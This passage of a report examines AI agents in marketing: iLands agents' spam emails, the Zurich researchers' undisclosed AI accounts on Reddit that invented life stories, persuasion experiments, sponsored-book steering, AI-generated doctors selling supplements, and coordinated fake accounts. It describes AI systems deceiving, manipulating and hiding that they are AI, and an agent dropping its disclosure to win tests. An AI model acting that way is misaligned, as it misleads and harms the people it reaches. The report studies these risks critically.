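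In September 2026, journalists and academics described a flood of emails from these agents. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) counted more than a dozen sales pitches in three days, mostly offers to do research for around $25. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) reported that one agent asked a games site for access to its announcements section to advertise a five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure.

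Some agents appealed to pity. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes one called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a preteen child. Yun wrote that its listing had received "zero orders in 26 days" and that its token budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me." The appeal misleads by emphasizing the threat to Yun's survival, though both statements may well be true and Yun said openly that it was an AI. By Tang's figures, only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out of tokens, and the company was covering much of the cost.

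Most of the burden came from the number of emails. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails from iLands agents in roughly a week. Tang apologized, said a review had found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the emails, and added an unsubscribe option. If the review is right, many agents independently chose Sebo as a promising recipient. Each may have sent only one or two polite emails, so someone checking any single agent's log would see nothing unusual.

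In August, iLands said that more than 700 of its agents had accounts on X. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports that by October 23, 5,210 of 77,508 active agents had posted, interacted or updated a profile there at least once.

Few of these agents seem to earn much. One of the emails that Koebler received offered a story about agents selling while "almost nobody's buying." The successes listed on iLands's website are mostly single payments of between $20 and $105. The site features Pip, an agent that wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work and got a paid commission. A month after apologizing for the emails, iLands was advertising one that had worked, which gives users a reason to let their own agents try the same.

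## Hidden AI accounts on Reddit and what experiments show about AI persuasion

Yun, the iLands agent that appealed for orders, told people it was an AI, but other AI accounts have posed as people. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran such accounts on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted in r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who makes them reconsider, and the researchers counted deltas to measure how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. The accounts sold nothing, but like marketing agents, they posted in public and were judged by a metric.

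### The Zurich experiment

Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts after the study, and that Reddit had removed 21 of them. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

According to the researchers' preliminary draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 replies to each post. An AI judge compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first read up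 to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, fine-tuned on past successes | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
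| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

These figures probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the AI's success rate. The 137 deltas amount to 7.7% of all 1,783 comments, which is still nearly three times the human rate, though the two counts may not treat follow-up replies in the same way. The human rate also includes every careless remark, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. Comparing the AI with individual regulars partly avoids this last problem, and in that comparison the personalized replies did better than about 99% of users.

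Reading someone's history added about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Replies from the model fine-tuned on successful comments seem to have done worse, but fine-tuning may not be the reason, because those replies all came from GPT-4o while the other two conditions mixed three models.

### Invented lives

The accounts often supported their arguments with personal experience. Examples in the forum moderators' April 2025 post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), include accounts posing as a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One account wrote as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15.

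Readers treat such a story as evidence because someone who has lived through an event presumably knows something about it. Customer testimonials serve the same purpose in marketing, as do the medical degrees claimed for AI-generated doctors who sell supplements. A human checked every comment from the Zurich accounts for harm, and these stories passed, so the researchers evidently did not consider a made-up life story harmful.

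According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025. Reddit removed 21 of the accounts, which shows that a platform can find signs that readers miss, but the other 13 were still active when the moderators made the experiment public.

In a complaint to the university, the moderators wrote that its ethics commission had authorized arguments based on values and that the researchers had switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also said that the risks were minimal, that it had no power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the commission.

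Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quoted Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university then told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers apologized and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The draft therefore remains the only account of the results, and outsiders can't check the numbers behind it.

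### What makes a model persuasive

Deltas come from people who asked for counterarguments, and some may be given out of courtesy. The best controlled evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a set of three experiments published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

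Current leading models moved opinions by about 10 points. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later. The researchers then varied one feature at a time and checked how many of the models' factual claims were accurate.

| Change | Added effect on opinion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher in larger models, if later training is the same |
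| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 in the newer GPT-4o |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 | Not reported |

The method in the third row resembles how a posting agent tests drafts. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This made a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small seller could therefore get much of the benefit without access to the best models. Fine-tuning on the most persuasive past conversations had no measurable effect, which is consistent with the disappointing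 result on Reddit.

Persuasion and inaccuracy rose together, but probably not because false claims persuade better than true ones. The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. A model that has to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Similarly, the few false claims in El and Zou's sales pitches explained little of the higher win rate.

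An honest seller may therefore lose few sales by removing false claims, but buyers are still unprotected from an agent that nobody checks. If every feature were set to maximize persuasion, the models would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation. Nearly seven of those claims (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one under average conditions.

### The small effect of personal data

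People fear personalized persuasion partly because of experiments like *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a topic for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Its advantage was about a third of a point on the five-point scale that participants used. Without the information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

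However, the study was small, and its estimate of the increase in the odds of agreement ranges from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and tried several ways of personalizing, none of which added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results and the one-point difference on Reddit suggest that personal data usually helps only a little, so a posting agent loses little by being unable to tailor a public post to each reader.

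### Steering shoppers toward sponsored books

All these experiments concern opinions, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices between products. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalog of 5,495 titles, and the participants expected to receive the book they picked. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading AI models. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

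| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

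The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. If participants had chosen at random, about 20% of their picks would have been sponsored books. A chatbot that tried to persuade them tripled that share, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and linked them to what the shopper had said, but rarely invented facts about them. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. These caveats and flat descriptions best predicted whether a shopper chose a sponsored book, though this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Checking for false claims would flag almost none of these conversations. A posting agent that can mention rival products could use the same tactic, but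 not in a post about a single product.

The "Sponsored" labels and the warning made a difference of 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. People may see a label on a product without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Warning people about the chatbot itself also has a limited effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it corrected a misconception they held about economic policy. The warning made the correction 28% less persuasive.

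Participants could then keep their book or take one dollar instead. Those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept it about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced them. But in every group, more than 60% took the dollar, although no book in the catalog cost less than $2.99. Most people evidently didn't care much which book they had picked. People are easy to steer when little is at stake, so the result is weaker evidence about larger purchases, such as a mattress or a pension.

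AI conversation can also raise sales in real shops, though the effect is smaller than it was on the book choices. According to Tannenbaum's paper on Javo, Fang and colleagues found in a 2025 trial on a large cross-border retail platform that a generative AI chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service. Return rates did not get worse.

### From conversations to public posts

These experiments overstate how persuasive the same words would be in public. The chatbot had one attentive listener who answered back and had agreed to take part for money, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can leave a post after half a second.

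Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting with the AI. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 with GPT-4.5. Conversation added another 2.9 and 3.6 points, about a third of the total effect. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but their test was smaller. Better models may not make single messages much more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that gains from larger models shrink sharply, apparently because smaller models already write coherently and stay on topic.

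A post may persuade each person less than a chat does, but it can make up for this by reaching more people. If a chat moves one person by nine points and a post moves each of 1,000 readers by a tenth of a point, the post produces about eleven times as much total change, although no single reader would notice any. An experiment with a few hundred participants couldn't detect a shift of a tenth of a point, but a shop with enough readers could still see the effect in its orders.

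Replies restore some of the back-and-forth of a conversation. When a follower asks under a post whether the mug leaks, the agent can tell what worries that person and make more claims about it. Other readers see the exchange too. The Zurich comments were also each written for one person and posted publicly. An agent that also replies to comments on its posts is probably more persuasive than one that only posts, and a check limited to its original posts would miss the most persuasive things it writes.

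### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading someone to buy a good mug does them no harm. A workable test for telling persuasion from manipulation is whether people would still accept the reasons they were given if they knew how and why the message reached them. An argument that relies on the experience of an invented rape survivor fails this test, because readers would lose their reason to accept it once they learned the survivor wasn't real. The book experiment came close to running the test directly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and why the chatbot had praised them, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it.

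But the shoppers had not read the books yet, so they couldn't tell whether the advice was bad. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) builds an economic model around this delay. A platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good or bad, and some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them, such as their appearance or a hidden cost that comes later, stops the user from noticing how bad they are.

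Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and after that the user discovers the truth at a rate γ. If the user keeps buying a glossy bad product, the average time to discovery is

$$\frac{1}{\rho}+\frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Before the platform has AI, it knows no more than the user about which products look better than they are. With AI, it can predict this from the behavior of similar customers. The user doesn't realize that the platform knows this, so doesn't become suspicious of what it recommends.

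The platform's knowledge can help the user, because in this model only bad products are glossy. Let μ be the share of good products and λ the share of bad ones that are glossy. A product without gloss is good with probability

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{no gloss})=\frac{\mu}{\mu+(1-\mu)(1-\lambda)}.$$

If half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy, two-thirds of the non-glossy products are good. A platform that avoids glossy products will therefore recommend better ones on average. The platform has a reason to avoid them when gloss fades quickly, because users would soon stop buying a bad product. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users then benefit from the platform's knowledge. When gloss lasts long enough, selling glossy products is more profitable, and users are worse off than if the platform had learned nothing. In that case, offering more products makes users even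 worse off, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from.

The platform in the model earns money from the same user indefinitely. If a posting agent is judged only on orders within seven days, gloss that wears off on the eighth day doesn't hurt its results. The claim "Hot all day" loses its gloss on the first afternoon, so an agent judged on repeat purchases would learn to avoid it. The claim that a supplement gives healthier joints in six months keeps its gloss after the refund period ends. Unlike the platform in the model, an agent can also add gloss by rewriting the post.

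The model assumes that quality is a fact that eventually becomes known, which fits products better than opinions. For opinions, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose DeliberationBench, which compares shifts in people's views during AI conversations with those in deliberative polls, where citizens hold organized discussions of an issue. There are no such polls for products like travel mugs, so a seller has to rely on what customers think after using the product.

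### What it costs to admit being an AI

Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI can reduce sales, which gives sellers a reason not to do it. *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received a sales call from either a chatbot or an employee. The chatbot sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers weren't told what it was. When they were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt with the chatbot and thought it knew less and cared less, although its competence was the same.

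Disclosing later reduced the loss. Customers' earlier experience with AI also reduced it, which suggests the effect should shrink as people get used to chatbots. The newer studies mostly find smaller losses, but they measure different things.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes an experiment in which a truck-sharing platform used a voice chatbot to call 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start what it was. Adding filler words and interjections to make it sound more human improved the results, even with the disclosure. A company can therefore meet a duty to disclose and still try to make people forget the disclosure by giving its chatbot humanlike speech.

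According to Tannenbaum's figures, Javo sold about as well as human staff even though it introduced itself as an AI. However, its customers had chosen to open a chat, unlike people who answer a sales call.

The most cited figure on AI advertising comes from New York University's business school, NYU Stern, which reported that ads made entirely by generative AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Disclosing the AI's involvement cut the click-through rate by about 31.5% in a field test, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both effects apply to the same ad, a labeled AI ad gets about 18% fewer clicks than an unlabeled human one, so using AI increases clicks only if it isn't disclosed.

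*AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without any labels. It compared 4,633 "sibling ads", AI-generated and human-made images that the same advertisers ran under identical conditions. The AI images got more clicks, but only when they did not look AI-generated.

Not every test has found that AI labels make ads less effective. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that the research company MediaScience showed 900 Americans video ads with four kinds of AI label and found no significant decline in brand choice or liking. If the groups were equal in size, fewer than 200 people saw each version, too few to rule out a modest effect. The test did not measure clicks.

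In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly varied summaries of customer reviews for 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying website. Some summaries listed strengths and weaknesses, and others only strengths. Each group had about 22,000 users.

| Summary | Purchases without a label | Purchases with an "AI-Generated" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengths and weaknesses | 70 | 38 |
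| Strengths only | 85 | 87 |

With the balanced summary, the AI label increased appointments with dealers from 1,752 to 2,164 but cut purchases almost in half. The researchers think buyers trusted the AI to have read all the reviews and therefore took the listed weaknesses more seriously. Purchase numbers are small, but the drop is about three times what chance would typically produce. A seller who must label AI text could avoid the loss by leaving out the weaknesses, which would make the summary less honest.

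The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an advertising trade body, cites the 31.5% loss of clicks in a framework that reserves labels for cases where AI could materially mislead consumers, according to MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third*. It also warns of "label fatigue". The argument has some merit, since a label on a retouched background protects nobody. But the framework lets advertisers decide what could mislead, and they lose clicks when they label an ad.

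A posting agent could learn to hide that it is an AI without anyone intending it. If it can change the whole text of a post, including the sentence that says an AI wrote it, it may test a version without that sentence. Even the smaller losses from disclosure in these studies would be enough for that version to win often. Where the law requires disclosure, the owner would then be breaking the law because of an edit that nobody requested. The simplest precaution is to put the disclosure where the agent can't change it, for instance in a fixed label that the publishing software adds to every post and reply.

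## AI-generated doctors selling supplements on TikTok Shop

Sellers of dietary supplements promote their products with invented doctors, much as the Zurich researchers' accounts claimed invented careers to win arguments. Many of these sellers are affiliates on TikTok Shop, the store inside the TikTok app. They post videos that link to a product and earn a commission on each sale made through the link.

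The best-documented case is Rosabella, a supplement brand owned by Ambrosia Brands of New York. It sells beetroot products and capsules of moringa, the powdered leaf of a tropical tree. People, not a posting agent, made the decisions at every step, but they used AI tools to do most of what such an agent does. Who got paid depended on a commercial metric.

### From a copied script to a commission

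In February 2026 Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, explained on YouTube how he had made "Nigerian SECRET to CLEAN LIVER!!", a video that got 1.3 million views on TikTok. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes his method. Chang copied the script from another account's video and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the supplement. He generated two characters, a Black woman speaking on a stage and another in a surgical mask pointing up at her. He chose the voice from a list of synthetic ones he had made earlier, with names like "Sad Black Woman in Car".

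Chang advised other creators to match the avatar to the buyer, such as using a 50-year-old avatar for a product aimed at 50-year-olds. He called health products for older people "an extremely profitable niche" in the United States, where people worry about their health and have no free care.

Commissions affect affiliates the way sales results affect a posting agent. Affiliates repeat whatever earned money, drop the rest, and copy each other. An affiliate can see how many views a rival's video got but not how many bottles it sold. The brand knows more about sales because it owes a commission on each one. A job listing on Rosabella's LinkedIn page sought an editor to make ten AI videos a day from preset scripts, based on "proven formulas". If a brand passes on such formulas, each affiliate can learn from everyone's sales, while a lone posting agent learns mainly from its own.

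Videos are also cheap enough that sellers can afford for most of them to fail. Kaur's *Your Wife Won't Recognise You* repeats the findings of a New York Times investigation into hundreds of AI-generated supplement ads. The Times visited a Chinese agency with 40 employees that said it made about 1,200 AI videos a day for various brands, at about $10 each. If a sale earned a commission of $5, two sales would pay for a video.

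### What the sellers say they earned

Chang says in his YouTube titles that he made $67,420 from a single video and $51,000 a month in profit. Luca Washenko, Rosabella's founder, said in a recruiting video that the brand had paid creators more than $400,000 in the previous month and that some individuals had made over $300,000. At a meetup, Washenko called Chang on stage and gave him a Rolex.

Nobody outside the business has confirmed these amounts, and large numbers attract new affiliates. 404 Media's *LARPING* describes influencers who fake income dashboards to sell courses on getting rich. There is no evidence that Chang or Washenko did this, but a rough calculation gives some reason for caution about the $67,420. At an assumed commission of $10 a bottle, earning that much would take 6,742 sales, or one for every 193 views. If 3.3% of views led to a click, as in Meta's AdLlama trial, about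 one in six people who clicked would have had to buy. That rate is high, though possible for a video that appeals to worried people. The figure might also be total sales rather than Chang's share.

A February 2026 recall of its moringa capsules gives a firmer indication of Rosabella's size. The recall covered 1,224,208 units, according to RegDataLab's *H-0546-2026 Class I Ongoing* (2026), a copy of the official record. Some of those units may never have reached a customer, and the record doesn't show how many were sold through AI videos.

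### Humann's lawsuit and Ambrosia's defense

Humann, which makes a competing product called SuperBeets, sued Ambrosia in February 2026. It argues that false claims about Rosabella's beetroot products undermine public confidence in other beet products, including its own.

| Humann's allegation | Evidence reported outside the complaint |
| --- | --- |
| All or nearly all of the "doctors" in the TikTok posts it cites are AI-generated and fictitious | 404 Media found many similar videos on TikTok, including an AI-generated man in a lab coat |
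| The videos make unfounded claims about health benefits | 404 Media found videos that seemed to make "wild promises" |
| Rosabella coached creators in a private Discord channel on making AI-generated ads | Washenko called himself one of the lead coaches on the Rosabella server |
| Ambrosia directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of videos and ads | Job listings for AI video editors, and the Rolex given to Chang |

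Ambrosia responds that Humann has alleged no facts that plausibly show Ambrosia "induced or materially contributed to" these third parties' actions. The evidence in the right-hand column makes it hard to believe that Ambrosia didn't know about the AI videos. But coaching people to make AI videos differs from telling them to invent a doctor or a cure, and the case may depend on that difference.

404 Media had earlier asked Rosabella about Doublespeed, a company that runs AI influencers. Rosabella replied that it did not use "any AI-generated accounts" to promote its products, and credited its popularity to content from real customers and creators.

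As of late July 2026, 404 Media had reported no ruling on the allegations, and it said it was unclear whether Rosabella's conduct was illegal or whether a competitor could win such a case. Kelley Drye's *Cat Fight Ends Up in Court* describes a similar suit involving cat litter boxes, in which Meowant accuses its competitor PetPivot of engaging two TikTok influencers to post fake reviews. The videos link to PetPivot's shop, but it is not clear how Meowant knows that PetPivot directed them.

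Ambrosia's defense depends on having independent people between the brand and the video. A company that runs its own posting agent has no such people. It could still say that it never asked for a fake doctor, and that may well be true if the agent found the idea by testing.

### The recall is a separate matter

Public health agencies' findings about Rosabella concern contaminated moringa capsules, not beetroot or advertising. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's outbreak summary, *Salmonella Newport and Salmonella Kentucky/Moringa Leaf/Feb 2026* (2026), ten people in eight states fell ill. Three went to hospital and nobody died. A sample from one patient's home matched the outbreak strain, but investigators never found the source of the contamination. Ambrosia Brands recalled 52 lots, apologized and stopped buying from the supplier of the leaf powder.

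Comparing the ads with a product record would not have caught the contamination, because the company presumably didn't know about it when it sold the capsules. The choice of audience still mattered. The strain resisted all the antibiotics doctors commonly recommend for salmonella, and CDC's *Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Moringa Powder Capsules* lists adults over 65 and people with weakened immune systems among those at risk of severe illness. Chang described much the same people as the best customers for supplements.

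Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old retired truck driver with an autoimmune disease, ordered Rosabella's moringa after seeing ads on Facebook. She took it for months before learning of the recall. She had no symptoms of salmonella, but her other health problems got worse during that time, and she told the Times she couldn't tell whether the capsules had contributed. A supplement buyer may never find out whether the product worked, so refunds and complaints are a poor measure of the harm.

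### How a sales target leads to sick people

Chang chose older buyers deliberately, but an agent could end up with the same audience without any instruction. Let n_g be the number of people in group g who see a post, and p_g the share of them who buy. Then

$$\text{orders}=\sum_g n_g\,p_g .$$

The agent sees only the total, but a group that buys readily has a large influence on it. The figures below are invented.

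| | Viewers | Orders, "daily wellness" video | Orders, "end your joint pain" video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People without joint pain | 9,000 | 9 | 3 |
| People with chronic joint pain | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 29 | 43 |

The second video sells more, so the agent writes the next one about pain too. The agent has no health data and no concept of a vulnerable buyer. The platform's ranking then shows the video to more people like those who stopped to watch. After a few rounds, most of the audience may be in pain.

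The same process would bring a good walking stick to people who have trouble walking, which is what advertising is supposed to do. It becomes harmful when the product doesn't do what the video promises. People whose treatment has failed have the strongest reason to hope that a new claim is true, and they lose the most if it isn't. One ad in the Times investigation claimed that a herbal supplement had helped with stage 3 kidney disease better than medication. A patient who believed it might stop taking medicine that works.

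Commissions can also determine what gets sold. Mallory DeMille, who investigated Rosabella for Conspirituality's *The AI Slop Machine is Worse Than You Think*, told 404 Media that the men behind Rosabella used to be dropshippers, who sell goods that another company stocks and ships. DeMille said they could have sold anything and chose supplements because there was so little oversight. An agent working for a mug shop can't make that choice, but one that could pick any product on TikTok Shop and was judged on commissions could well choose supplements too.

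Human influencers also sell supplements irresponsibly. McEvoy (2026), in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*, cites an analysis of 105 supplements promoted on Instagram by German influencers, none of whom warned about overdoses or drug interactions. The council, a supplement trade group, says that AI did not create the problem but made such tactics easier. That seems right, though a tactic that costs $10 and needs no real doctor to take part can spread much further. The audience is also large. A Pew survey described by Osmonbekov (2026) found that half of American adults under 50 get health advice from influencers and podcasts, and that they mostly come across it by chance.

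The ads have since become stranger. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) describes a commercial for herbal supplements in which a cartoon landscaper sings about getting the secret of longevity from the wife of a Jewish billionaire heir. The ad combines sex, an antisemitic conspiracy theory and health fears, each of which can stop someone from scrolling past.

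### Tearful sellers and invented customers

Other sellers use pity instead of authority. The Verge's *AI grifters are creating fake Black people to sell Shein junk* (2026) describes Aliyah, an apparently AI-generated Black woman who weeps because nobody buys her handmade belt buckles. The video includes a written appeal to white women to keep watching for 13 seconds to save her business. This targets the ranking algorithm as much as buyers, since watch time counts as engagement. The account's most popular video got 6.5 million views. The buckles cost around $40, and the fast-fashion retailer Shein sells them for a quarter of that, according to Shopifreaks' *The Verge investigation finds AI-generated Black avatars selling Shein dropship products* (2026).

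Jeremy Carrasco, who works on detecting AI videos, estimates that his team finds up to 100 accounts a day that use AI avatars to sell products. The videos The Verge found were very similar, but Carrasco said most of the accounts weren't coordinated, according to AIChief. Sellers who copy whatever works can produce the same story without coordinating, which makes it harder to infer a common owner from similar posts.

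Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (July 2026) describes videos in which AI-generated teenagers are bullied for selling Christian clothing. The videos lacked the AI labels that Meta and TikTok require, and some of the accounts disappeared after Semafor contacted the platforms. AFP's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026) describes AI-generated sellers with Down syndrome who claim to face similar abuse. Advocates told AFP that such videos harm disabled people who run real businesses and reinforce the stereotype that people with the condition need pity, effects that the fake shop's sales figures would not show.

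The Guardian found in June 2026 that ordinary brands were also using AI-generated influencers to present what looked like real customer experiences, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). One of the companies, Maket, described this as small-scale testing of marketing hooks, or attention-grabbing opening lines, according to AInauten's *Brands using AI-generated influencers to promote products on social media*. But a test on a public account reaches real people, who can't know they are part of it. Non-disclosure agreements prevent some creators of these AI influencers from talking about the work, according to the OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026).

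The consumer group Which? says 70% of people made at least one mistake when identifying the real and fake videos it showed them. That doesn't mean 70% would fall for any given fake. Comparing accounts is sometimes easier than judging one video. Media Matters found the same AI-generated face on different TikTok accounts, presented in one place as a doctor and in another as the sister of an actress's stunt double.

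### What an agent could take over

| Step | Who did it for Rosabella | Could an agent do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a successful script and rewrite it | Affiliates | Yes |
| Generate the speaker, voice and video | Affiliates, with several AI tools | Yes, if its owner connects those tools |
| Publish, read the results and adjust | Affiliates | Yes |
| Recruit and coach more affiliates | Washenko and other coaches | Largely unnecessary, since the owner can run more copies of the agent |
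| Hold the accounts and collect the money | Affiliates | A person or company still has to |
| Make the product, test it and recall it | Ambrosia and its suppliers | No |

Agents could therefore do most of the work that affiliates do now. Carrasco's team has already seen AI-generated shopkeepers that answer comments automatically. The steps that involve physical goods and legal identity are harder to automate, and they are also where an investigator can find someone responsible. But even there, finding that person can be difficult, because anonymous companies run many of the online-only supplement brands, according to the Times.

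Replacing the affiliates with AI agents wouldn't necessarily make the videos less honest. Human approval, which companies often present as a safeguard, didn't stop the Rosabella videos, and the people who approved them earned money only when a video led to a sale. A language model earns no commission, and its developer may have trained it to refuse to pose as a doctor. Its owner could still ask for "a trustworthy man in a white coat" without mentioning medicine, and use sales data to decide what he says.

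## Many accounts acting as one: coordinated posting by agents

A supplement brand that replaces its affiliates with copies of one agent runs many accounts itself. If each account has its own name and face, viewers will think many people recommend the product. This is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which several accounts work together while misleading people about who runs them.

The number of accounts matters because people treat separate recommendations as separate evidence. In an invented example, a reader thinks a massage roller is as likely to be good as bad, and a good roller is 1.5 times as likely as a bad one to earn any given buyer's praise. After n independent buyers have praised it, the odds that it is good are

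$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid n)}{P(\text{bad}\mid n)}=1.5^{\,n}.$$

Ten such buyers raise the odds that the roller is good to about 58 to 1. If the seller wrote all ten posts, they are almost no evidence of quality, since the seller would praise a bad roller too. The posts may still describe the roller accurately and mislead readers only about how many people wrote them.

### Meta's definition and commercial spam

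Facebook developed the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for political operations. An early announcement, *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2018), stressed the importance of free elections and concerned a network that originated in Iran. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) made clear that the policy also covered domestic and non-government campaigns. Social Media Today reported that by 2024, Meta had traced 39 covert networks to Russia, 31 to Iran and 11 to China.

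A later version of the policy applied only to operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", so it did not cover a company selling massage rollers. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, no longer includes that condition. It applies when false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Another page on Meta's site still describes an effort to manipulate public debate, so it is unclear how far the change extends in practice.

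Meta mostly deals with money-driven networks under other rules. In one earlier case, it removed tens of thousands of accounts, Pages and groups for artificially inflating the distribution of content, according to ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook*. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) puts such networks in its chapter on fraud. One network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages used AI-generated posts to attract victims for gift-card fraud. Another operation mass-produced about 575,000 accounts in Pakistan, probably to stockpile them.

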